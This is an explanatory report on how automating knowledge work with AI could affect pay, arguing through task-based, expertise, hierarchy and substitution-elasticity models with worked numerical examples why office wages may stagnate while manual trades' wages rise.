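# How automating knowledge work affects wages: why office pay may stagnate while manual pay rises

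## The claim and the economics behind it

Automating knowledge work means using computer systems to do tasks that people used to do at a desk, such as drafting a contract, reconciling accounts or writing software. Knowledge work produces information or decisions, and a person could in principle do it at a computer, away from the customer. Manual work, such as wiring a house, laying pipe or lifting a patient, requires someone to be physically present. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of desk tasks that machines can do, and economists have tried to work out how this affects pay for both kinds of work. One answer is that the pay of knowledge workers will stagnate or fall while the pay of electricians, carers and nurses rises, contrary to about four decades of experience in rich countries.

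Mike Rowe, a television host who promotes the skilled trades, gave the popular version of the claim at an AI summit in July 2025. He said AI was coming for the coders but "not coming for the electricians", as Axios reported in *Blue-collar revenge* (2025). *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues more cautiously that plumbing, nursing and construction stay largely unaffected because dexterous movement is harder to automate than high-level reasoning. It adds that skilled trades may become "relatively more valuable" than mid-level desk work.

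The word "relatively" is important here. The claim combines statements about the level of knowledge pay, the level of manual pay and the gap between them, and some of these can be true while others are false. The hourly wages below are invented examples, already adjusted for inflation.

| | Office worker | Electrician | Office pay as a multiple of the electrician's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $30 | 1.67 |
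| Office pay falls, trade pay rises | $45 | $36 | 1.25 |
| Both rise | $52 | $36 | 1.44 |
| Both fall | $40 | $28 | 1.43 |

The gap narrows in every case, but the office worker is worse off in only two of them, and in one of those the electrician is worse off too.

Published models often belong in the "both rise" row. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* describes one by the economists Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, in which language models raise total real income by about 8.7 percent. Real wages, meaning pay measured by what it can buy, rise in every occupation, but least for administrative workers and scientific technicians. High-school dropouts gain most, at around 9.3 percent. Carpena and Galle took the productivity gains from an experiment on management consultants and scaled them to other occupations by how exposed each one is to AI, which they say rests on strong assumptions.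 *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) formalises only the part of the claim about relative pay. In its model, the premium for cognitive over manual work falls as the stock of AI grows, which follows almost directly from the assumption that AI complements manual labour more than cognitive labour.

A pay gap can widen because one group's pay rises or because the other's falls. The last big change in the American pay gap came in the 1980s, when college graduates pulled away from other workers. *What Does Human Capital Do?* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2012) showed that much of the widening came from falling pay among less educated workers. Between 1979 and 1992, real earnings fell by about 11 percent for men with a high-school diploma or some college, and by about 18 percent for men who had dropped out of high school.

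### How a market sets a wage

In a competitive labour market, an employer keeps hiring until one more worker would cost more than that worker brings in. OpenStax's textbook chapter *The Theory of Labor Markets* gives the example of a firm with a fixed stock of equipment, where each extra worker adds less than the one before. The first adds 4 units an hour, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. Each unit sells for $4, so the four workers add $16, $12, $8 and $4 an hour. If the going wage is $8 an hour, the firm hires three people. All three earn $8, although the first adds $16.

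Economists call the extra output the marginal product of labour. In a competitive market:

wage = price of the output × output added by the last worker hired

This is why a job's pay may not match its usefulness. A city needs plumbers, but a plumber's wage depends on how much one more plumber would add, which depends on how many the city already has.

AI can change each part of the formula. If software drafts contracts for next to nothing, the price of a contract falls, and an hour of a lawyer's work is worth less unless the lawyer produces many more contracts in that time. If cheap design and scheduling let an electrician finish more jobs in a day, the electrician's marginal product rises. And if former office workers retrain as electricians, the value of an additional electrician falls, as in the textbook's row of numbers, from $12 towards $8 and $4, even though the work itself hasn't changed.

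Most of the models behind the claim use the competitive wage, which is a first approximation. A firm that has to cut its price to sell more gains less from each hire. In OpenStax's second case, the four workers bring in $16, $9, $4 and $1, so at a wage of $8 the firm hires only two. Unions and minimum wages also affect pay, as do public budgets, especially for nurses and carers.

### Tasks, and how easily one input replaces another

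Machines rarely replace a whole job at once, so Acemoglu and Autor distinguish tasks from skills. A task is a unit of work that produces output, and a skill is a worker's ability to perform tasks. A job is then a bundle of tasks, and automation removes some of them.

The distinction has consequences for pay. In the older standard model, technology simply makes one group of workers or another more productive, and any such improvement raises real wages for everybody. That model cannot produce the falling pay of the 1980s unless the group in question grows. With tasks it is easy. A machine takes over part of what a group does, the group crowds into the tasks that remain, including some it is less good at, and its pay can drop even though the economy produces more. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, reduces this to one line for the simplest case, in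 which no group takes tasks from another:

change in a group's real wage = growth of output − share of the group's tasks lost to automation

Suppose automation takes over 10 percent of a group's tasks. The group's pay falls by about 6 percent if the automation raises output by 4 percent, but rises by about 5 percent if it raises output by 15 percent. Automation therefore hurts the workers it displaces most when it saves little money.

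How automation affects the wages of workers whose tasks are not automated depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If the price of one input halves and the elasticity is 2, buyers use four times as much of it relative to the other input, so relative spending on it doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much, and relative spending on it falls by roughly 30 percent. Inputs are called gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

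A cook and a recipe are complements. If recipes become free, a restaurant with one cook serves hardly any more dinners, and nearly all the money goes to the cook. For a customer who wants $50, a cash machine and a bank teller are substitutes. As machines get cheaper, the bank moves withdrawals to them and spends less on tellers.

The claim about wages involves both substitution and complementarity. AI can substitute for a bookkeeper, but bookkeeping and pipe-laying are complements in running a plumbing firm. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build on this difference. In their model, AI easily replaces people within what they call the intelligence sector, but that sector's output combines with physical production only in fairly rigid proportions. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from science, where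 computers invert matrices at great speed but people still decide which matrix to invert.

Kording and Marinescu largely assume how rigid the proportions are. They take their elasticity from estimates of how capital and labour combine in manufacturing, so their baseline assumes that physical and knowledge work are complements. That is plausible for plumbing, but less so for services that a customer might accept through a screen. They themselves note that it would be bad for wages if virtual services could easily replace in-person ones.

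### Which jobs count as manual

Economists have long classified work as cognitive or manual, and as routine or non-routine. Kording and Marinescu classify it by whether the worker has to be physically present, which groups several highly educated occupations with the trades.

| Job | Cognitive or manual | Remote or in person |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Cognitive | Remote |
| Surgery | Cognitive, with skilled handwork | In person |
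| Classroom teaching | Cognitive | In person |
| Nursing | Both | In person, apart from records and telephone advice |
| Plumbing | Manual, with diagnosis | In person |

Whether a job requires physical presence is a better test of what AI can replace than whether its product is knowledge. Teaching produces knowledge, and AI can write good lesson materials, but someone has to manage the classroom. Kording and Marinescu cite research finding that American school districts that taught remotely during the pandemic did significantly worse.

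Nursing is harder to classify because nurses turn patients and change dressings but also read test results, spot deterioration and write up records. Gardels reports in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* that the economist David Autor expects AI to raise the value of nurses' work by giving them access to expertise that once only doctors had. This is a different reason for higher pay than the electrician's. A hospital porter also has to be on site but has much less to gain from access to medical expertise.

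Sorting jobs by whether they require physical presence also breaks the link between manual work and low education, since surgeons and teachers have degrees and many payroll clerks do not. By Restrepo's figures, about 35 percent of employed American women without a college degree worked in routine office jobs in 2022, down from 55 percent in the 1960s. If AI takes over that work, some of the heaviest losses would fall on people without degrees. The college wage premium, which is the pay gap between workers with and without a degree, could then hold steady or widen while desk work loses value.

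### The pattern that AI would reverse

The usual account of the American pay gap is a race between education and technology. The metaphor comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, and Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz made it the title of a 2008 book. New technology raises the demand for educated workers, and schools and colleges raise the supply. The pay premium for educated workers rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when it grows more slowly.

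Acemoglu and Autor re-ran a classic regression on American data for 1963 to 1987. They estimated that the pay of college workers relative to non-college workers would have grown by about 2.7 percent a year if the ratio of college to non-college workers had stayed constant, and that each 10 percent rise in that ratio lowered relative pay by about 6 percent. Growth in the supply of college workers then slowed. According to Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, schooling rose by nearly 0.8 years per decade among Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.27 years per decade among those born later. The college wage premium rose from 1980 until 2015.

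The same regression implies an elasticity of substitution of about 1.6 between the two groups, and most estimates lie between 1.4 and 2. These estimates make the claim about AI harder to support, because at that level of substitution a technology that makes the educated group more productive raises its relative pay, as computers seem to have done. AI would lower the relative pay of knowledge workers only if it replaced them in their tasks, or if substitution between desk and physical workers differed from substitution between graduates and everyone else. Both are possible, but the historical estimates do not establish either.

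Computers also replaced people in routine work, the kind that follows rules a programmer can write down, such as assembly, record-keeping and payroll. By Restrepo's estimate, American workers without college lost 25 percent of their tasks to computer-driven automation between 1980 and 2016, while graduates were largely safe from it. When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than others, its relative pay fell by 17 percent, and this displacement accounts for about 80 percent of the rise in the college premium. Acemoglu and Autor found that the middle of the job market shrank as a result. Sales, office, production and operative jobs fell from 58.9 percent of American employment in 1979 to 44.5 percent in 2010, while employment grew in professional work and in low-paid personal services.

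The age of the pattern depends on whether one looks at demand or pay. According to research described in *AI Is Waging War on White-Collar Jobs. It Won't End Well* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), innovation has favoured occupations with more education for two centuries, and AI could be the first major technology to reverse that. The business school IMD says instead that engines and power tools narrowed the gap between manual and mental work from 1870 to 1970, and that computers began to widen it only afterwards. These accounts could both be right. In Katz's series, white-collar pay premiums fell between 1910 and 1960, but a large increase in the number of high-school graduates explains much of the fall, so demand for education could have been rising throughout.

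Katz found that the race account overpredicts the college premium of the 2020s because the premium stopped rising around 2015. That was about seven years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the flat premium is poor evidence that AI has begun to close the gap. Other measures do not show a flat gap. The Economist's *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong* reports that white-collar workers earn a third more than otherwise similar blue-collar workers, and that the difference is still growing.

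AI may break this pattern because it learns from examples and needs no written rules, so it can do the non-routine desk work that protected graduates from earlier software. The effect on their pay depends on which of their tasks are automated. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers, yet *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent.

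Manual workers' pay depends first on whether customers spend what they save on cheaper knowledge work on in-person services or replace those services with virtual ones. It also depends on how easily workers can change occupations. A paralegal can learn to drive a van in weeks but needs years to qualify as a nurse. In Carpena and Galle's model, easy movement spreads the losses across many workers, while obstacles to movement concentrate them in the exposed occupations. Robots could also erode the advantage of manual workers, but so far their prices have fallen slowly. Kording and Marinescu put the price of an average industrial robot at more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, whereas the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months and would fall fivefold in about fourteen months.

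The answer can also depend on whether pay is compared with other workers' pay or with prices. An electrician whose pay rises by 5 percent while prices rise by 6 percent earns more relative to an office worker with no raise, but can buy less than before.

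## How automation changes pay within a knowledge occupation

### AI's cost as a ceiling on pay

Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $30 an hour to reconcile bank accounts, and the bookkeeper finishes ten an hour. Each reconciliation costs the firm $3. If software does the job equally well for $2, the firm has no reason to pay a person more than $20 an hour for it. In general:

highest hourly wage for a task = cost of one unit from AI × units a person produces in an hour

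Pay can be well below this ceiling, so the $2 software would not lower the pay of a bookkeeper who already earns $18. The ceiling applies to individual tasks, not to whole jobs. If a bookkeeper reconciles accounts in the morning and advises clients in the afternoon, it applies only to the morning's work.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar ceiling for an economy in which computers can do every kind of work. Copying a person's work takes a certain amount of computing power, or compute, and in the long run:

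wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to copy the person's work

Once machines can do a task, a person doing it can earn no more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If a machine needs three units of compute at $5 each to do an hour of drafting, a drafter can earn up to $15 an hour. If other industries bid the price of a unit up to $8, the limit rises to $24. Wages don't fall to zero, because compute is scarce and has other uses. If people still do all of some kind of work, they earn less than this limit, since employers would otherwise have switched to machines. People who can do several tasks specialise in the one that takes the most compute to copy.

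The cost of AI also includes the cost of checking its work. If a system summarises a contract for $1 and a colleague on $60 an hour spends six minutes checking the summary, the employer pays $7. Someone who writes four reliable summaries an hour can therefore earn up to $28 an hour before the AI becomes cheaper. If the price of an AI task halves every six months, as Kording and Marinescu estimate, the system's summary will cost 25 cents within a year. The check will still cost $6, so the most that person can earn will only fall to $25 an hour.

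*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) examines this difference between the cost of automating work, which falls exponentially, and the cost of verifying it, which depends on human time. It also warns that firms may profit from deploying systems without checking them. In this example, a firm that skipped the check would pay 25 cents a summary, which would lower the ceiling to $1 an hour, at least until mistakes began to cost the firm money.

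Failed attempts also raise the cost of using an AI agent. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes measuring an agent's "hourly cost" on tasks it completes half the time, by dividing the cost of doing such a task by the hours a person would need. If each attempt at a two-hour task costs $20 and half fail, a success costs $40 on average, or $20 per human hour, not counting the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

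If AI can't do the work as well as a person, its low price doesn't limit pay. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it considers the figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from the March 2026 record and made only small contributions, so employers had no cheaper alternative to people for this work at that time.

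Wages may not fall at once even when the ceiling drops below current pay. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so they may first freeze pay and leave vacancies unfilled.

### Cheaper output and the demand for workers

AI can also raise the demand for workers by lowering prices, because customers buy more when prices fall. The price elasticity of demand measures how much more they buy. An elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1.5 percent.

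Suppose AI doubles the output of each worker, and people still do part of every job. Suppose also that wages are the only cost and that competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price then halves, and sales grow by a factor of 2 to the power of the elasticity. Each worker now produces twice as much, so:

workers needed at the old wage, relative to before = 2^(elasticity − 1)

| Price elasticity | Output sold | Customers' spending | Workers needed at the old wage |
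|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | +41% |

Tax returns probably belong in the top row, since a household files one a year whatever the price. Software may belong in the bottom row, because many small firms would like custom programs that they can't afford. An occupation can also move up the table as customers get what they wanted and further price cuts bring in fewer new orders.

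Doubling output is a big change compared with the gains in experiments so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the productivity gain at 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. With a 25 percent gain, the same formula gives 11 percent fewer workers at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12 percent more at 1.5.

The example is optimistic for workers because it assumes that customers get the whole saving. If the firm has to pay for the AI, or keeps some of the saving as profit, the price falls by less. With an elasticity of 1.5 and a price cut of 30 percent, sales rise by 71 percent. Since each worker produces twice as much, the firm needs 15 percent fewer people. The price would have to fall by at least 37 percent for the firm to keep all its workers.

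How far pay moves depends on whether workers can leave or join the occupation. If they can do neither and automation doubles each worker's output, the price has to fall until customers buy all of it. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, the price falls to a quarter of its old level. Each worker sells twice as much at that price, so pay halves. At an elasticity of 1.5, the price falls by 37 percent and pay rises by 26 percent.

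If workers can enter or leave the occupation, employment changes too, so pay changes less. Suppose each 1 percent rise in pay attracts 2 percent more workers, and each 1 percent fall drives 2 percent away. At the low elasticity, pay then falls by 13 percent and employment by 24 percent. At the high elasticity, pay rises by 10 percent and employment by 22 percent.

All of this assumes that the extra output needs people. If AI can reconcile accounts without a bookkeeper, a firm that wins twice as many clients will buy more AI, and bookkeepers gain nothing from the growth in demand.

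### Which tasks the machine takes

So far, this report has treated an hour of a clerk's work as the same before and after automation. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation also changes who can do the job.

Autor and Thompson's argument depends on jobs being bundles of tasks that employers can't easily split up. Professionals who travel for work file their own expense claims, for example, because only they know what each expense was for. Workers must therefore be able to do every task in the job that machines don't do. Autor and Thompson also rank tasks by the expertise they require and assume that a person can do any task at or below their own level. Under these assumptions, only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation.

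If software takes over the easy tasks, workers have time to do more of the hard ones, and their pay rises because no new people qualify for the work. Pay falls if software takes over the hardest tasks, because many more people can do what remains and they enter the occupation. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, which led to more drivers on lower pay. Economists call this simplification, and it is central to Althoff and Reichardt's model of AI and wages.

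In the formal version of the argument, machines take over easy tasks before hard ones. Pay in an occupation rises as machines take over its easier tasks, then drops suddenly to the level of unskilled work when they take over the hardest one. In this model, rising pay is therefore weak evidence that an occupation is safe.

The two kinds of clerk illustrate both directions. The figures come from Autor and Thompson, who adjusted the pay for inflation.

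| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980, inventory clerks were paid more than accounting clerks. Computers then took over the skilled part of the inventory clerks' job, pricing and record-keeping, and left them with counting and stocking. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping to computers but kept the complex reconciliations and problem-solving.

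Autor and Thompson tested the argument on 303 American occupations by measuring the expertise each one requires. They took job descriptions from government handbooks of 1977 and 2018 and scored the words in each task. A word counts as expert if it is rare and used mostly in one field. "Elasticity" qualifies because people seldom use it outside economics, but "pernicious" doesn't because it is used in all kinds of writing, though rarely. Proofreaders score near the bottom quarter of the workforce and electricians near the top quarter, so the measure doesn't simply give desk jobs higher scores. It measures managers' expertise poorly because their official tasks include vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

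Autor and Thompson then used a language model to match the tasks of 1977 with those of 2018 by meaning, to identify the tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. File clerks, for instance, stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data on computers.

Occupations with more expertise tend to pay more, even when their workers are similarly educated. Those with one standard deviation more expertise, about three quarters of the gap between proofreaders and electricians, paid roughly 15 percent more in 1980 and 18 percent more in 2018. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay grew by about 1.8 percent more than elsewhere, but its employment grew by about 5 percent less. An occupation whose list of tasks grew by 10 percent, however, had about 3 percent higher pay and about 14 percent more jobs.

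These correlations could have other causes, so Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which made up two thirds of the tasks that disappeared. For each occupation, they calculated how its average expertise would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. The result depends only on what the job was like before most of the automation. Relative to other occupations, pay fell where the calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose where it predicted a gain.

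The result for pay is fairly convincing, but the effect is small compared with everything else that affects wages. Taken alone, changes in expertise account for about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations.

The result for jobs is weaker. In the test based on routine tasks, expertise has no clear effect on employment until Autor and Thompson drop four occupations, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They also had to leave out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because every task in those jobs was routine, which left nothing to score. Machines took over several of these jobs almost entirely. The theory assumes that some human tasks always remain, so it offers little guidance on occupations that AI can do from start to finish.

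What happened to accounting clerks may have other explanations. Autor and Thompson assume that demand is elastic, but they acknowledge that customers may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. That would fit the clerks' total pay, which was about 5 percent lower in 2018 than in 1980 if hours per clerk stayed the same, although the economy had grown a great deal. Some of the 39 percent wage rise may also reflect a change in who does the job rather than raises for typical clerks, and the data are not precise enough to separate the two. As for inventory clerks, warehouses grew with online shopping, so easier entry is unlikely to explain all of the growth in their numbers.

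The same AI software can raise pay in one job and lower it in another. Autor and Thompson point out that basic coding is a minor chore for a senior software engineer but the main skill of a junior developer. Pay can shift similarly within an occupation. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) finds that the premium for experience in occupations exposed to AI has risen for people early in their careers and fallen for those later in theirs.

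Automation's effect on pay can also change direction over time. Amazon's inventory systems first automated the mental part of warehouse work. If robots now take over the lifting and carrying, there would be fewer jobs, but those jobs could become more technical and better paid.

### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Autor and Thompson treat each occupation separately, but much knowledge work happens in teams, where juniors pass difficult cases up to seniors. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms as hierarchies of this kind. They find that who gains from AI depends on whether it can carry out projects alone or only give advice.

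In the model, people differ only in knowledge, defined as the share of problems a person can solve unaided. Workers take on projects, each with a problem to solve. A worker who gets stuck asks a more knowledgeable colleague, called a solver. Answering takes time, so a solver can support more workers if those workers know more and ask less often.

Suppose each worker can solve half of all problems, the solver can solve 95 percent, and answering a question takes half as long as a project. Each worker needs help on half of their projects, so one solver can support four workers. The team completes 3.8 projects in the time one project takes, compared with 2.95 if the same five people worked separately. The firm exists because it allows the solver's knowledge to be used on four projects instead of one.

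AI then arrives as a large supply of agents with identical knowledge. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more agents than people can work with, so some agents carry out projects alone. The rent for an agent therefore equals what it can produce alone. A person with exactly the same knowledge is interchangeable with an agent and can't earn more than that rent, so the price ceiling now applies to a whole job. Before AI, everyone earned more than they could produce alone, so this person's pay always falls.

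The effect on everyone else depends on how much the AI knows. The table shows the results of Ide and Talamàs's formulas for a population whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, assuming that answering a question takes half as long as a project. Pay is measured in completed projects.

| Share of problems the person can solve alone | Before AI | AI solves 42.5% and works alone | AI solves 85% and works alone | AI solves 85% and only advises |
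|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The less capable AI that works alone competes with junior staff. In this example, AI agents are plentiful and can solve more problems than many human juniors, so the best solvers switch to supervising them. The remaining human workers have to get help from less knowledgeable colleagues than before, and the least knowledgeable workers lose a quarter of their pay. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in research on investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that juniors used to do.

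The more capable AI works both as a junior and as a solver. People at the bottom now gain because they get good help cheaply, and those at the top gain because they can hand routine projects to capable agents. Experienced professionals who solve 85 percent of problems lose, because anyone can now pay to use an AI with the same knowledge.

If the AI can only advise, it no longer competes with workers for projects. There are more AI agents than workers need for advice, and the rest have no other use, so the advice is free. In the example, everyone who could solve up to about 73 percent of problems alone earns 0.85, which is the AI's success rate. The most knowledgeable people lose more than a fifth of their pay because their advice is no longer scarce and they have no AI agents to supervise.

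Total output is always higher when AI can work alone. In this example, however, average pay is higher when AI can only advise, because the extra output from autonomous AI goes to the owners of the computers. Ide and Talamàs therefore conclude that rules limiting AI's autonomy would reduce both inequality and output.

The model may also explain why some studies seem to disagree. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant in a customer support centre mostly helped the less skilled agents. Berger and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the first study measured the effects of AI used as an adviser, while the employers in the second were treating AI as a junior colleague. That is plausible, but neither study was designed to compare the two kinds of AI. Most real products,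 such as legal software that reviews documents but can't argue a case in court, fall between the two.

An occupation's average pay can fall even though many of the people now in it have gained. Satellite navigation only gives taxi drivers advice, and in the model this should help the least knowledgeable. Thompson says that drivers' pay fell, but this need not contradict the model, because the people who gain in it are those who previously knew too little to earn much. A newcomer who can now work as a taxi driver thanks to navigation may be better off even while an experienced driver earns less.

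Several of the model's assumptions favour workers. Each project is worth the same however many are completed, so a glut of contracts or reports can't push prices down. There are always more projects than people and machines can handle, so nobody is unemployed. When Ide and Talamàs drop the second assumption and let computing power outgrow the supply of projects, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. If the AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people lose out.

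People's knowledge is also fixed in the model, so a firm that gives its junior work to AI loses nothing later. In practice, many senior workers learned their jobs by doing junior work.

### When pay falls, stalls or rises

Demand and expertise together affect pay. In the earlier example, AI doubles output per worker in an occupation, the price falls in step with costs, and each 1 percent change in pay changes the number of willing workers by 2 percent. The example here keeps those assumptions, but AI also changes how many people are qualified for the work that remains.

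| Qualified people willing to work at the old wage | Price elasticity 0.5 | Price elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% more, because AI does the hard tasks | Pay −22%, jobs −20% | Pay +2%, jobs +36% |
| No change | Pay −13%, jobs −24% | Pay +10%, jobs +22% |
| 29% fewer | Pay unchanged, jobs −29% | Pay +22%, jobs +5% |
| 40% fewer, because the remaining work is harder | Pay +7%, jobs −32% | Pay +28%, jobs −2% |

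Pay falls most when AI takes over the expert tasks and customers have little use for more output. People who previously couldn't do the job then compete for a shrinking amount of work. Routine translation may be an example, if software produces the draft and anyone fluent in the target language can tidy it up.

Pay stays flat while jobs decline when the number of qualified people shrinks about as fast as the need for them. This can also happen if workers easily find similar pay elsewhere, or if many are close to retirement and the firm doesn't replace them. In these cases, wage data alone would not show AI's effect on the occupation.

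Pay rises for a smaller group of workers when AI takes over the supporting tasks and the remaining expertise takes years to acquire. Accounting clerks fit this description, on Autor and Thompson's reading. Those who stay benefit, but their average pay does not reflect the half a million jobs that disappeared. When demand is elastic, pay can rise without large job losses even if the work gets somewhat easier. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give a more cautious picture. They show that when an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks, pay stays flat or falls if those were the expert tasks, and rises if they were not.

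Every row of the table applies only if people still do part of the work. Once AI can do the whole job, including the checking, the cost of using it limits pay in the occupation, no matter how much customers buy.

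## Why manual pay can rise when knowledge work gets cheap

Cheaper desk work can raise an electrician's pay by making an hour of wiring worth more, even if the electrician works the same way as before. A small model with two groups of workers shows how large the effect could be.

### Two groups of workers who cannot change places

Suppose that everything an economy produces takes manual work, M, and knowledge work, C. Knowledge work can come from people or from AI, and one unit of AI does the work of one knowledge worker. Total output, Y, is:

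Y = [0.5 M^r + 0.5 C^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

Here s is the elasticity of substitution between manual and knowledge work, and the two 0.5s give them equal weight. *Consequences of automating remote work*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the same kind of formula to estimate how much the economy would grow if AI did all the work that people can do from home.

Each wage is the marginal product of that kind of work, so differentiating the formula gives:

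manual wage = 0.5 × (Y/M)^(1/s)

knowledge wage = 0.5 × (Y/C)^(1/s)

Each wage therefore depends on output per unit of that kind of work. If AI adds to the supply of knowledge work, C and output grow while M stays the same, so manual pay rises. Because only one of the two inputs has increased, output grows by a smaller percentage than C, so knowledge pay falls.

With one unit of each kind of labour, output is 1 and both wages are 0.50. Adding one unit of AI raises C to 2. If s is 0.6, output rises to 1.36. The manual wage rises to 0.5 × 1.36^1.67, or 0.83, and the knowledge wage falls to 0.5 × 0.68^1.67, or 0.26. The owner of the AI also earns 0.26. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

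| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Manual wage | Knowledge wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Manual pay rises in every row, even where manual and knowledge work are good substitutes. The direction of the change doesn't depend on complementarity, as long as AI does only desk work and nobody changes groups. Complementarity determines the size of the split. Dividing one wage by the other gives:

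manual wage ÷ knowledge wage = (C/M)^(1/s)

When C doubles, this ratio rises from 1 to 3.2 if s is 0.6, but only to 1.4 if s is 2. With s at 0.6, a plumbing firm has little use for twice as many estimates and invoices, so their price drops sharply and most of the gain goes to the plumbers. With s at 2, customers switch to cheap services such as video consultations, which supports knowledge workers' pay and limits what plumbers can charge.

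The economy grows less when the two kinds of work are complements, but manual workers get a larger share of the output. Their share rises from 50 to 61 percent if s is 0.6 and falls to 41 percent if s is 2. Manual pay grows faster than output when s is below 1, at the same rate when s is 1, and more slowly when s is above 1.

Complementarity stops being an advantage for manual workers when there is a great deal of AI. If s is 0.6, the manual wage can never exceed 2.83, however much AI the economy adds, because a fixed amount of manual work can support only so much output. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". If s is 2, there is no such limit, and manual workers earn more than they would with an s of 0.6 once C reaches about 80 times its original level.

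### Why knowledge pay falls in this model

In this simple model, adding AI always lowers office pay. A unit of AI is interchangeable with a knowledge worker, so each extra unit makes knowledge work less scarce and reduces how much the last unit of it adds to output. Office pay would stagnate instead only if something else offset this effect.

General productivity growth could offset the fall in office pay. Suppose that, apart from AI, productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year and raises both wages equally. If s is 2, the knowledge wage takes about 11 years to return to 0.50, by which time the manual wage has reached 0.71. If the AI arrives gradually over those years, office pay looks roughly flat while manual pay rises by 41 percent. If s is 0.6, the recovery takes about 43 years.

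Knowledge pay can also hold steady if AI is an imperfect replacement for people. Suppose AI and knowledge workers have their own elasticity of substitution within C. More AI then lowers knowledge pay only if:

elasticity between AI and knowledge workers > s ÷ manual workers' share of income

When manual workers earn half of all income, the threshold is 1.2 if s is 0.6 and 4 if s is 2. A lawyer who uses AI for research but still has to judge the case might be below it, while a translator whose customers accept machine output is probably above it. So the same AI could lower pay in one office and leave it unchanged in another.

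### How easily can desk work replace manual work?

In the two-group model, one unit of AI raises manual pay by 78 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 4 percent if it is 10. Epoch AI considers elasticities from 0.5 to 10 for remote and non-remote work, and thinks the higher values are more likely.

Its main evidence comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers moved to remote work in 2020, yet GDP was only 9.2 percent lower in the second quarter than at the end of 2019, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. If remote work were a poor substitute for on-site work, the loss should have been larger. A rough statistical fit gives an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns against relying on that number.

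The shift to remote work is weak evidence about whether knowledge work can replace manual work such as plumbing or nursing, because an accountant who moves from an office to a kitchen table does the same knowledge work as before. Epoch AI notes that many tasks may never have needed an office. The tasks that moved online were also the ones best suited to it, and government spending supported the economy at the time. Some online substitutes, such as video calls with doctors, were probably worse than the originals, and GDP may not capture the difference.

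Epoch AI also uses estimates for skilled and unskilled labour. A review of 682 estimates found that most lie between 1 and 3, but that the true figure may be closer to 4 because journals tend to publish lower estimates. But skilled workers include surgeons and teachers, who have to be on site. Epoch AI's lower limit of 0.5 comes from models of how consumers choose between food and other goods, so it applies to labour only by analogy.

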